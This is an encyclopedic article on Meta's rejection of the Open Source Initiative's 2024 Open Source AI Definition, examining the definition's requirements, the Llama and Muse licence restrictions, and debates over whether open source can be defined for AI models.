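# Meta's October 2024 Rejection of the Open Source AI Definition

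## The definition and Meta's reply

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) at All Things Open, an industry conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The OSAID sets out the conditions an artificial intelligence system must meet to count as open source. The OSI is a non-profit founded in 1998 that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rejected the definition the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Meta had a direct stake because it advertised Llama, its family of large language models that developers can download and run themselves, as open source, and Llama does not meet the OSAID's conditions.

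Meta distributes Llama under its own licence, which excludes some users and some uses, and denies that AI has a single definition of open source. Critics accuse the company of open-washing, which means presenting a product as open source, or as more open than it is, to gain the reputation or legal benefits of openness. Press reports of the Open Source AI Definition were not always accurate, so any judgement on these points has to start from the wording of the definition and of Meta's reply.

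### What open source means for software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. A program called a compiler then translates it into a form that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Someone who receives only the compiled form can use the program but cannot easily find out how it works, let alone change it. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that permits recipients to use, change and redistribute it.

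The underlying idea comes from the free software movement. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. Changing a program and publishing the changes requires access to its source code. The Foundation defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", so it is whatever form the developer edits, and a deliberately scrambled version does not count.

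The Open Source Initiative (OSI) turned similar principles into a test for licences. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten criteria, which the OSI adapted from the guidelines of Debian, an operating system project. A licence must let anyone sell or give away the software and must allow modified versions. Point 2 requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Point 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, so a licence may not, for example, bar use in a business or in genetic research. Several other points close loopholes, such as making the rights depend on a non-disclosure agreement or on one particular product.

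The OSI reads these rules strictly. Some countries restrict the export of certain software. Under the OSI's notes on point 5, an open-source licence may warn users about such laws and remind them to obey, but it may not include the restrictions in its own terms. A licence that breaks even one criterion of the Open Source Definition (OSD) is not an open-source licence.

### Why a model does not fit the pattern

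A large language model is made differently. Its developers collect a very large amount of text, write code to filter and prepare it, and write more code to train the model. Training adjusts numbers called weights, or parameters, until the model predicts text well. To run the model, a user needs the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and code that runs that architecture with the weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the model produces a given answer.

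Which of these things is the source code? The weights have some claim to the title, because developers often adapt a model by training it a little further from the weights they have, without starting again. But a person who holds only the weights cannot see what the model learned from, and cannot take out part of the data and train it afresh. The training data have a claim too, since they shape everything the model does. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* the organisation rejects that claim. People programmed the Linux kernel, it argues, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running kernel from its source, whereas even the creators of a model struggle to repeat its training exactly. Practitioners also do not necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model. (Many in the open-source community disagree, and regard anything short of the full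 data as a compromise.)

In its report on the drafting, the Open Source Initiative wrote that it had realized by 2022 that "a simple translation" of the OSD would not work for AI. Its main task was to work out what point 2, the preferred form for making modifications, means for a model. It first planned to finish in 2025, but the partners it consulted feared that European regulators would write their own definition first, and the board set October 2024 as the deadline.

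Meta's staff took part in this work. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that by March 2024 the OSI had gathered a group of about 70 people, including representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon. Volunteers formed four working groups. Each examined one system and voted on which of its components a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share it. Two Meta employees, Davide Testuggine and Jonathan Torres, were in the group on Llama 2. When the OSI added up the votes of all four groups, the code for training and running a model, its architecture and its parameters ranked as required, but the training datasets only as "maybe required". The drafts were based on that ranking.

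### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative begins the OSAID with a slightly altered version of the four freedoms. An open-source AI system is one that people may use for any purpose without asking permission, study and inspect, modify for any purpose, and share for any purpose, with or without modifications. To exercise these freedoms, people need the preferred form for making modifications, which for machine learning consists of data information, code and parameters.

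*Data information* is a description of the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must supply three things under this heading:

1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that cannot be shared, which covers where the data came from, their scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected them, how they were labelled, and how the developer processed and filtered them;
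2. a listing of all publicly available training data, and where to obtain them;
3. a listing of all training data that third parties can supply, and where to obtain them, including for a fee.

Developers must release the data information under OSI-approved terms, so disclosing it under a confidentiality agreement would not comply.

*Code* means the complete source code that the developer used to train and run the system, under an OSI-approved licence. It must fully specify how the developer filtered the data and trained the system, including the settings. This goes further than the rule for ordinary software, where nobody has to release the compiler along with the program. The Open Source Initiative argues that compilers follow common standards, so a programmer can usually find one, but training code is not standardised, and without it an outsider could not repeat or vary the training.

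*Parameters* are the weights and other configuration settings. The OSAID says a developer might include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from important intermediate stages of training. The OSI deliberately wrote of approved "terms" for parameters rather than approved licences. Lawyers do not yet know whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, the weights may be free by their nature and a licence may be the wrong instrument. The terms must still secure the same four freedoms, so the looser word does not allow restrictions on use. Developers may, however, require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, a condition long familiar from software.

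The OSAID applies these requirements to the parts of a system as well as to the whole. A developer who releases "Open Source weights" must also provide the data information and the code that produced them. If a company releases its weights without restrictions but withholds its training code and the details of its data, it has released an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights people can download. Under the OSAID, neither that model nor its weights are open source. Changing the licence alone would therefore not make Llama compliant. Meta would have to remove both of the obstacles SiliconANGLE reported, a commercial restriction on applications with more than 700 million users and the lack of comprehensive details about the training data.

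The OSAID does not require developers to release all their training data. Some reports got this wrong. Gizmodo's *What Does Open-Source AI Actually Mean?* listed training data among the components that a developer must make freely available, and EMARKETER's *New industry definition of open-source AI challenges Meta’s Llama model* said that training data "must be publicly accessible". The OSI made an exception for data that developers cannot legally share, such as medical records. Developers must instead describe such data in enough detail that a hospital, for instance, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

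The OSI's explanations are not fully consistent on this point, which may excuse some of the confusion. According to its FAQ, developers must share open training data, meaning data that anyone may copy, modify and pass on, and the preferred form for modification includes all data that a developer can legally share. The text of the OSAID requires only a list of the public data and where to find them. The difference is small for data already on a public website. It would matter more for a dataset that a developer had made itself and could lawfully release but preferred to keep, since under the OSAID's text a full description would arguably be enough.

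The OSAID also does not address safety. The OSI regards the responsible development and use of AI as a separate discussion in which governments have a role, and it does not prevent developers from following ethical principles. But a developer cannot use the licence to forbid harmful uses, because the first freedom covers use for any purpose.

Version 1.0 is still the latest version of the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the organisation has begun a series of gatherings on the definition's future, two years after its release.

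### What Meta answered

Meta gave its reply to The Verge, and other outlets repeated it. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*, a brief summary of The Verge's report, has the fullest wording and names the spokesperson as Faith Eischen. Eischen called the OSI a "partner" with which Meta agreed "on many things", but said that Meta did not agree with this definition. Eischen added that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that writing one is a challenge because previous definitions "do not encompass the complexities of today's rapidly advancing AI models". Meta would keep working with the OSI and other industry groups "regardless of technical definitions", Eischen said.

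This short statement contains several claims, and not all of them support Meta's conclusion. Meta and the OSI agree that the older definitions fit AI badly. The OSI had reached that view two years earlier and wrote the OSAID for that reason. The poor fit explains why a new definition was difficult to write, but it is hardly an objection to the new definition. At most, it is an objection to judging Llama only by the OSD, which was written for software.

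The claim that no single definition exists was a fair description of October 2024. The OSAID was hours old, and the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, had published its own definition earlier that year. SiliconANGLE noted, though, that this earlier definition listed many of the same requirements, so the existence of more than one definition did not by itself help Llama. Eischen may also have meant the stronger claim that AI is too varied or moves too fast for any one definition to hold. That would be a real argument against the OSAID, but Eischen did not develop it in the statement. The published quotations also contain no mention of a specific requirement that Meta finds unreasonable, or of another test that Llama would pass.

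When Meta promised further cooperation, it had already been cooperating through its two employees in the Llama 2 group, though their work did not commit the company to the outcome. The Open Source Initiative recorded complaints from some unnamed companies that the drafting went too fast for their staff to obtain an official position from management. It is unclear whether Meta was one of them. Meta's promise was to make AI "more accessible and free responsibly", and the word "responsibly" arguably hints at a substantive difference. Meta's licence prohibits uses that could break the law or cause harm, whereas the OSAID permits no such prohibition.

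### The objection to a binary test

Meta had given fuller reasons two months earlier. On 22 August 2024 the OSI issued a draft of the definition, and The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* set out the company's position that month. Meta objected to a binary test of whether a model is open source. The magazine wrote that Meta appeared to believe the cost and complexity of developing large language models make a spectrum of openness more suitable. Meta also argued that only a few models complied with the OSI's definition and that none of them was state of the art.

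The idea of a spectrum has some merit. A model that anyone can download, run privately and adapt gives its users much more than one they can reach only through a company's website, and the OSAID does not account for the difference. But "open source" can still mean a particular point on that spectrum. The Free Software Foundation takes roughly this view of software. It accepts that non-free programs fall short by different amounts, but calls none of them free. Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that discloses far more about its OLMo model than Meta does about Llama, made the same distinction to The Economist. He praised the Llama models as a step in the right direction but added that "they are just not open source". To defend the label, Meta would need to show where on the spectrum open source begins and why Llama lies beyond that point.

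Stronger evidence supports the argument about compliance. Between May and July 2024, volunteers checked 13 systems against drafts of the OSAID. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists five models that passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Three more, BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon, would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2 failed, as did Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral from the French developer Mistral. Most volunteers could not find enough documentation to finish their reviews, and the OSI stresses that the results are not certifications. Even so, the models that passed were mostly research projects, and the well-known commercial models failed.

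How much this counts against the OSAID depends on its purpose. If it is meant only to describe a category correctly, the number of systems that qualify doesn't matter, and a company that chooses not to meet the criteria cannot complain about being left out. But the OSI also hoped to repeat the success of open source in software, and its board had insisted on positive examples "rooted in current practice". When no leading model meets a standard, users have few systems to choose from and companies have little reason to comply. To that extent, Meta had identified a practical weakness.

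Meta was free to carry on as before. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) pointed out that the OSI cannot stop anyone from calling a product open source. The OSI has no trademark on the phrase because it let its application lapse in 1999. In a statement preserved in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007), its then president Eric Raymond explained that the US trademark office would almost certainly have refused the application because the phrase was "too descriptive". The OSI would have to rely on "market pressure" instead, and Raymond asked the public not to buy software that claimed the name without meeting the definition. The OSI has even less leverage over AI, since it reviews only legal documents and does not certify individual systems.

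## What Llama's licence restricts

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejected Llama's licence long before it published the Open Source AI Definition. It first objected on 20 July 2023, two days after Meta released Llama 2 and announced it as open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI cited points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition and wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

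In early 2025 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) repeated the charge against the licences for Llama 3 and its successors. It wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that there was "no need to bring up" the new AI definition to judge them. This considerably weakens Meta's October 2024 reply, because even if Meta is right that AI has no single definition of open source, its licence still does not meet the definition that gave the term its meaning in software.

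The Llama licence defines Llama to include the code that Meta distributes for running, training and fine-tuning the model, and the OSD applies to that code directly. Meta could answer that the OSI wrote the OSD for programs, and the OSI's 2023 post included the caveat "even assuming" that the term "open source" can apply to a large language model. For the weights, though, the OSD is hard to apply mainly because of point 2, on source code. Points 5 and 6 concern who may use a thing and for what purpose, which is no harder to determine for weights than for a program.

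The Free Software Foundation, which judges whether software is free rather than whether it is open source, reached the same result. In January 2025 it evaluated the Llama 3.1 licence and concluded that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it", as Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) reported. The OSI endorsed the evaluation and added that the licence fails freedom 0 (the freedom to use the model for any purpose) as well as points 5 and 6 of the OSD.

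Meta has issued a new version of the Llama Community License with each major release. The table lists the main restrictions and the point of the OSD that each conflicts with.

| Restriction | Llama 2 and 3 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 to 4 | OSD point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
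| Using outputs to improve other language models | Forbidden | Allowed, with a naming rule | Allowed, with a naming rule | 6 (the ban) |
| Exclusion of people and companies in the European Union | No | No | Multimodal models only | 5 |

### The limit of 700 million users

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the user limit from its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, changing only the version number. The limit applies to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Until Meta agrees, the company has no rights under the agreement, so it may not use the model even for internal research.

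The count includes users of all the company's products, whether or not they contain Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives as examples the users of an internet service and the customers for a company's software or hardware. The count covers a single month, which for Llama 2 was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) noted, so a start-up that reached 700 million users a year later would have kept its rights to that model. The clause shut out companies that were already very large, and Fortune described it as a move to lock out rivals.

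Most developers will never approach the limit, and a company that receives Llama as part of a finished product from someone else is exempt from it. But Point 5 makes no exception for small groups. Slashdot's *'Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source'* quotes an analogy from Stephen O'Grady, co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." The OSI objected that a licence limiting competitors' use of Llama is no longer open source, though it did not dispute that Meta may want such a limit.

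### The acceptable use policy

Anyone who accepts the licence also agrees to a policy that lists forbidden uses. The Llama 2 policy groups them under four headings: breaking the law or violating other people's rights, activities that risk death or bodily harm, deception, and failing to tell users about a system's known dangers. Many of these uses, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, are crimes almost everywhere, but others are lawful, including military and nuclear industry applications and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery.

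Meta interprets at least some of these entries broadly. Its FAQ gives the example of an electric company that manages the city of Burlington's grid and is considering using Llama to help manage it. The policy prohibits this whether or not the particular use would be dangerous. A company that runs critical infrastructure may still use Llama for other tasks.

Such bans conflict with point 6, on fields of endeavour. The OSI singled out critical infrastructure and controlled substances as areas where the model might greatly benefit society. The Free Software Foundation objected that the licence gives Meta powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, by making laws.

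Researchers, government agencies and others can ask Meta to allow a use that its policy prohibits, and the company considers requests case by case. This may help a hospital or university that has a good reason and time to wait. However, it does not satisfy the definition, because the four freedoms include using a system without asking permission.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is longer than the Llama 2 version. One new entry forbids users from removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", or enabling functions that Meta has disabled. This arguably limits the freedom to modify the model as well as the freedom to use it, because people often retrain a downloaded model to change what it refuses to do. Another entry forbids using Llama with third-party tools designed to produce unlawful content.

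### Training other models on Llama's output

Developers often use the output of one language model to train another. They might, for instance, have a large model write thousands of worked answers and then train a smaller model on them. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models or their output "to improve any other large language model", with an exception for Llama itself and models derived from it. (Meta's FAQ describes this rule as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", which is broader than the licence text.)

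Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a 2024 line-by-line comparison of the two licences, shows the whole subsection struck out. A developer who uses Llama's output to create or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must still begin its name with "Llama".

The OSI's two posts do not discuss the output rules, but the original ban plainly restricted a field of endeavour, building competing language models. The naming rule is a much lighter burden, and open-source licences commonly require some form of attribution, but its reach is unusual. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that a model trained on Llama's output may contain no part of Llama, yet its developer must still put Meta's brand at the front of its name.

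### The exclusion of Europeans

In its 2025 post, the OSI also accused the newer licences of "excluding any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation". That was an overstatement, because the exclusion covers only multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. According to Meta's FAQ, it appears in the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, so it did not affect Llama 3.1. It applies to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but they may still use a finished product that contains such a model. An American company may sell that product in Europe and may have developers in its European office work on it.

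The OSI was right that Meta gave no explanation in the policy, and its claim became more accurate in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 as two models, Scout and Maverick. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, describes both as natively multimodal, so the clause covered the entire release. The licence notice in Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) confirms that the clause applies to Scout. A French start-up therefore could not build on either model, while an American competitor could build on both and sell the result in France.

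Even in its narrower form, the exclusion discriminates against a group under point 5. It is easy to miss because it is in the acceptable use policy, while the licence itself grants "worldwide" rights. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted the two passages together to make the point.

### Restrictions as safeguards

Meta defends its terms on safety grounds. In its FAQ, the company says the licence "balances open access to the models with responsibility and protections" against misuse. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back or filter what the model produces, so a contract is one of the few controls left.

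In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) also call licences with use restrictions a key tool for responsible development. They examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had use restrictions, while 61.5% had conventional open-source licences. A French government centre that advises digital regulators has said it prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

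It is less clear how much harm these licences prevent. If a user breaks the Llama policy, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta says it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what the model produces, so it relies on reports, for which the policy gives an email address. McDuff and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, concede that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". Software scanners are much better at finding licensed code inside a product than at finding out what someone uses it for.

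The prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone who intends to commit fraud or build a weapon. An established company has more to lose, and its lawyers will read the policy. The restrictions probably have the most effect on businesses tempted to post fake reviews or give unlicensed medical advice, and the least on the people who could do the worst damage.

The OSI's main objection, which would hold even if enforcement were perfect, is that developers cannot know in advance what people will do with a technology, good or bad. Its example is the Linux kernel, which now runs in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. It argues that even requiring users to obey the law causes trouble, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. The difficulty of predicting uses is a good argument against broad bans such as the one on critical infrastructure, where the same activity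 may be useful or dangerous depending on how someone does it. It is a weak argument against the ban on child abuse material, which no later discovery will make beneficial, so Meta could accept the OSI's reasoning and still keep a shorter list of banned uses.

The OSI also treats responsible use as "a separate conversation". The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026 and attacked "Responsible AI" licences, which list forbidden uses. As quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it argued that such licences also prevent people from using a program for the common good. It preferred public support for free tools and wider use of licences that keep modified versions free. Neither organisation offers much of an answer to harmful uses that are still legal, and a use policy could help there. But if Meta's restrictions do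 prevent harm, that is a reason to restrict Llama, not to call it open source.

The safety argument also covers only part of the licence. The bans on weapons development, malware and exploitation have an obvious protective purpose, but the user limit does not. A very large company could spread a harmful product further than a small one, but the licence sets no safety condition that such a company could meet, and the limit does not apply to a small company that grows after the release date. The old ban on using Llama to improve other models also looks commercial, because developers could make Llama itself as capable as they liked. The European exclusion can hardly protect Europeans from a model that they may use in an American product. Another clause ends the licence of anyone who sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. This protects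 Meta and other users of Llama from lawsuits, but it does not prevent misuse.

### Two releases in 2026

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model from its more recent Muse series, under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence only as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Under a separate heading, Meta reports that it gave the model additional safety training and tested it against the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. Those measures do not depend on users reading a contract, though someone with the weights could try to remove the model's caution through further training.

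In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, found that the new licence keeps most of the old restrictions: an acceptable use policy, a requirement to display "Built with Muse", and conditions that extend to the model's outputs and derivatives. The licence permits internal research and internal applications. It replaces the user limit with a revenue limit. By Lambert's reading, a company that deploys the model in its products needs a separate licence if its entire business earns more than $20 million a month.

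That is $240 million a year. Many mid-sized companies exceed that figure, whereas very few companies have 700 million users, so the new limit discriminates against more companies than the old one did. Lambert says developers of open models use such limits to claim a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to their models. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, which would make its use policy a weak safeguard as well.

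Two months earlier, Meta had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, with none of these terms. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported the launch on 10 August, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard OSI-approved open-source licence with no user or revenue limit and no list of forbidden uses. Meta built Glimmer to carry out tasks autonomously, so it evidently does not think every capable model needs a use policy. It may believe that only larger models need one, which would be a coherent position on safety but would not explain the revenue limit on Muse Spark Open.

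With Glimmer, Meta resolved every objection that the OSI had raised to the Llama licence under the OSD. The OSAID would still require the data information and the training code.

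## Whether one definition can fit AI

Meta's licence is only half of its dispute with the OSI. The company also argued that AI does not suit a single definition of open source. It gave its reasons piecemeal, partly in the August 2024 remarks that The Economist reported and partly in its October statement. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. The existing definitions of open source deal with software, and do not cover AI models.
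2. AI models are complex, expensive to develop and quick to change.
3. Therefore no single definition of open source AI holds, and openness is a matter of degree.

The OSI agrees that the software definitions do not cover AI and does not dispute that AI is complex, but it concluded that AI needed its own, longer definition. The facts Meta cites do not rule that out, because a system with many parts can be defined in more words, and a definition for a field that moves quickly may need a new version every few years.

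The point about cost may mean that a company that has spent heavily on a model needs to keep some control over it. Like safety, that is a reason to restrict the model, though not a reason to call it open source. But cost also limits what recipients can do with a model. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model again from scratch, so the training code and data may be of little use to most people who download it. Meta did not develop this argument in its published remarks, but it would be a reason to doubt that the OSAID requires the right components.

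### No agreed definition, or no possible one

Meta was right that people had not agreed on a definition, but this does not mean that nobody could write one. Eight months before the OSAID, Axios' *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* (2024) found no consensus in the industry and reported the view that openness in AI is a spectrum.

The OSAID did not produce agreement. Two weeks after its release, Kyle Mitchell (2024) wrote in *OSI AI* that the controversy over training data had already ruled out any claim to consensus. He also noted that the OSI had advertised the OSAID as the industry's "first" definition, which suggests that others will follow.

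People can disagree because each side has a clear definition and prefers its own. Bruce Perens, who is credited with writing the original Open Source Definition, thinks the matter is "incredibly simple". According to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), he would apply the original definition to both the system's software and its training data, which he would treat as the model's source code. Few models could pass, and FOSS Force considers the proposal too general to be of much use, but it is a single definition that is easy to understand.

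Meta does not seem to have thought the task hopeless at first. In March 2024 Jonathan Torres, the company's associate general counsel for AI and open source, told MIT Technology Review that Meta supported the OSI's effort to define open-source AI. If Meta later decided that the effort had failed, its objection is to this particular definition.

Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, comes closer to arguing that nobody should define the term at all. In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), she compares AI to "cloud" and "mobile", categories of products and services that she thinks it would have been very inappropriate to define. She says open-source software is ultimately all source code, while AI consists of many different parts.

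Brock makes a good argument against a definition that must cover everything people call AI. The OSI partly allowed for this by applying the OSAID's four freedoms to any AI system but its list of components only to machine learning. The argument is weaker against a definition for trained models alone, since these mostly have the same few components.

### What a person needs to change a model

The OSI's hardest problem was deciding what counts as the "preferred form" for modifying a model. Programmers make nearly every change to a program by editing its source code, but the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change. The weights are enough to teach a model a company's house style, while removing everything it learned from one newspaper may require the original training data.

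The Open Source Initiative's reason for the test is that everyone should have the same ability to fork a system, meaning to develop their own version of it, as the people who made it. This counts in favour of including the data, because the original developers have them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data are its source code, because they are how the model gets programmed. He concludes that the OSAID "makes no sense".

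The OSI answers, correctly, that models acquire their abilities in training and nobody programs them. Newspapers do not publish articles in order to program a model, but developers shape the model by deliberately choosing, filtering and mixing such texts. A contributor to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, wrote that collecting and curating a dataset seems to be most of the work on many models. Outsiders who cannot see the dataset cannot join in that work. This is a better argument than the comparison with source code because it holds whatever the data is called.

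### Patient records and the four classes of data

The OSI sorts training data into four classes by what people may legally do with it, and its FAQ sets out a duty for each class.

| Class | What others can do with the data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, modify and pass them on | Share them |
| Public | Inspect them for as long as they stay available | Disclose them and where to find them |
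| Obtainable | Acquire them, possibly for a fee | Disclose them and where to get them |
| Unshareable | Nothing, for legal reasons such as privacy | Describe them in detail |

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It uses openly licensed scans, medical articles from public websites, a commercial set of labelled scans, and the records of its own patients. The hospital would share the open scans, give the addresses of the articles, and name the seller of the commercial set. The patient records would stay private, but the hospital would have to describe what they contain, how it collected and selected them, and how its doctors labelled the scans. It would also publish its code and the model's weights.

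A second hospital could then collect its own patients' records in the same structure and train a version on them. It could also retrain without private records, using whatever other data it can obtain. The OSI leaves this choice to the user and compares it to choosing between kinds of open-source licence.

The second hospital could not look at the first one's records. If the model often missed pneumonia in elderly patients, the description might show that few of the records came from people over 70, which would suggest a remedy. If the cause was doctors mislabelling some of the scans, the description would probably not show it. Data information therefore replaces much, but not all, of the data's value.

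The OSI's legal reasons for the exemption extend well beyond medicine. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them. Copyright also varies between countries, and a large dataset will inevitably contain some protected material by accident. The OSI argues that requiring all data to be open would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers kept training on everything else.

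These are good reasons to want an exemption, but they do not show that the data are unnecessary for modifying a model. The OSI even accepts in its FAQ that all four classes of data can be part of the preferred form. A programmer who cannot lawfully publish part of a program's source code cannot call that program open source. The OSI is more lenient with models because it wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine.

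### Too lax or too strict

By the Free Software Foundation's standard, the hospital's model would instead be nonfree. In the statement that FOSS Force quotes, the Foundation refuses to call a machine learning application free unless all the training data and the scripts for processing them respect the four freedoms. But it adds that using a nonfree model could be "ethically excusable" if the model did a vital job such as diagnosing disease, its software was free, and users could retrain it.

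This seems the cleaner solution because it lets the hospital use its model without broadening the label to cover it, although it does little for a hospital that wants the label.

The two organisations agree more on theory than on the outcome. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a 2025 talk on the Foundation's behalf, Zoë Kooyman and Siewicz acknowledged that a model's non-software parts have no equivalent of source code. Someone defending the OSAID on the OSI's forum had already welcomed agreement on that "very fundamental point". But Kooyman and Siewicz also said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In April 2026, in a passage Slashdot quoted, the Foundation still listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need.

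Bradley Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, also finds the OSAID too lax, but is less certain about what should replace it. Kühn writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' rights in software. He considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but does not know whether it is the only way to respect users' rights. He expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

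Kühn would have preferred that the OSI publish recommendations for now. Companies had used free software for more than ten years before anyone wrote the Open Source Definition, but in 2024 the OSI had only a handful of large language models to study. Kühn argues that a definition that must fit existing systems tends to accept whatever the first companies did as legitimate. He also doubts that the OSI can tighten the rules later, because systems that had qualified as open source would then lose that status.

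Of all the criticisms, Kühn's most strongly supports the claim that open source AI has no single definition yet. But Kühn's argument is about timing, and it doesn't support calling Llama open source, because Kühn wants the eventual standard to protect users more strongly.

Other critics think the OSAID demands too much. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, recorded their argument in *What is Open Source AI*, a set of slides from January 2025. These critics argue that developers have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities without Meta's training code or data-processing code, so those components cannot be necessary for forking a model.

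This is a stronger objection than anything in Meta's statement. People occasionally patch compiled programs too, but programmers seldom modify their own programs that way. AI developers routinely retrain their own weights, so the case for calling weights a preferred form is much stronger than it was for compiled code. The derivatives cannot show, however, that weights are enough for every purpose.

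One could accept the objection and define openness by the weights alone, as the Open Weight Definition, reproduced by FOSS Force, does. It adapts the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition to weights and requires neither training data nor training code. But it keeps the rules against discrimination against persons or fields of endeavour, and Llama's licence breaks both. The difficulty of defining AI is a reason to argue about which components a developer must release, but it has little bearing on who may use them.

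### A graded alternative

If openness is a matter of degree, the degrees have to be defined. The most detailed attempt to define them came from a Linux Foundation project. *The Model Openness Framework* (Matt White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's development into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below.

| Class | What the developer releases |
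|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, evaluation results, a technical report, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper |

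The OSAID falls between the top two classes. It requires the data-preparation code, a Class I component, but not the datasets themselves. The OSAID resembles the framework because the OSI took the list of components for its working groups from an early version of it.

White and colleagues warn against treating the three classes as a gradient of openness, although the classes look at first like the spectrum Meta wanted. They separate completeness, which is how many components a developer releases, from openness, which is whether the licences are free of restrictions, and treat only completeness as a matter of degree.

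A release qualifies for a class only if every component in it has an open licence, and a licence with an acceptable use policy does not count as open. The paper excludes BLOOM, a large research model, from the classes for this reason. It also lists the Llama 2 licence among those that are not open source, so Llama would not qualify for even Class III.

Some writers treat openness as a spectrum. In the law review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) coin the term "open spectrum AI" for systems that are to some degree free and publicly available. They chose it to replace "open source AI", which they think fails to capture how complex these systems are. Their view of the technology is close to Meta's, but they argue for giving up the name that Meta was defending.

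### Trying the definition on existing models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested drafts of the Open Source AI Definition on existing systems before publishing it. The drafts did not require developers to release training data, but that decision rested on a provisional cut-off. The OSI had ranked components by its volunteers' votes and drawn an arbitrary line between "likely required" and "maybe required". It wanted to see whether a definition without compulsory datasets would admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama.

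It did: Pythia passed, and Grok, Phi-2 and Llama 2 failed. The OSI's report on the process attributes the failures to missing components.

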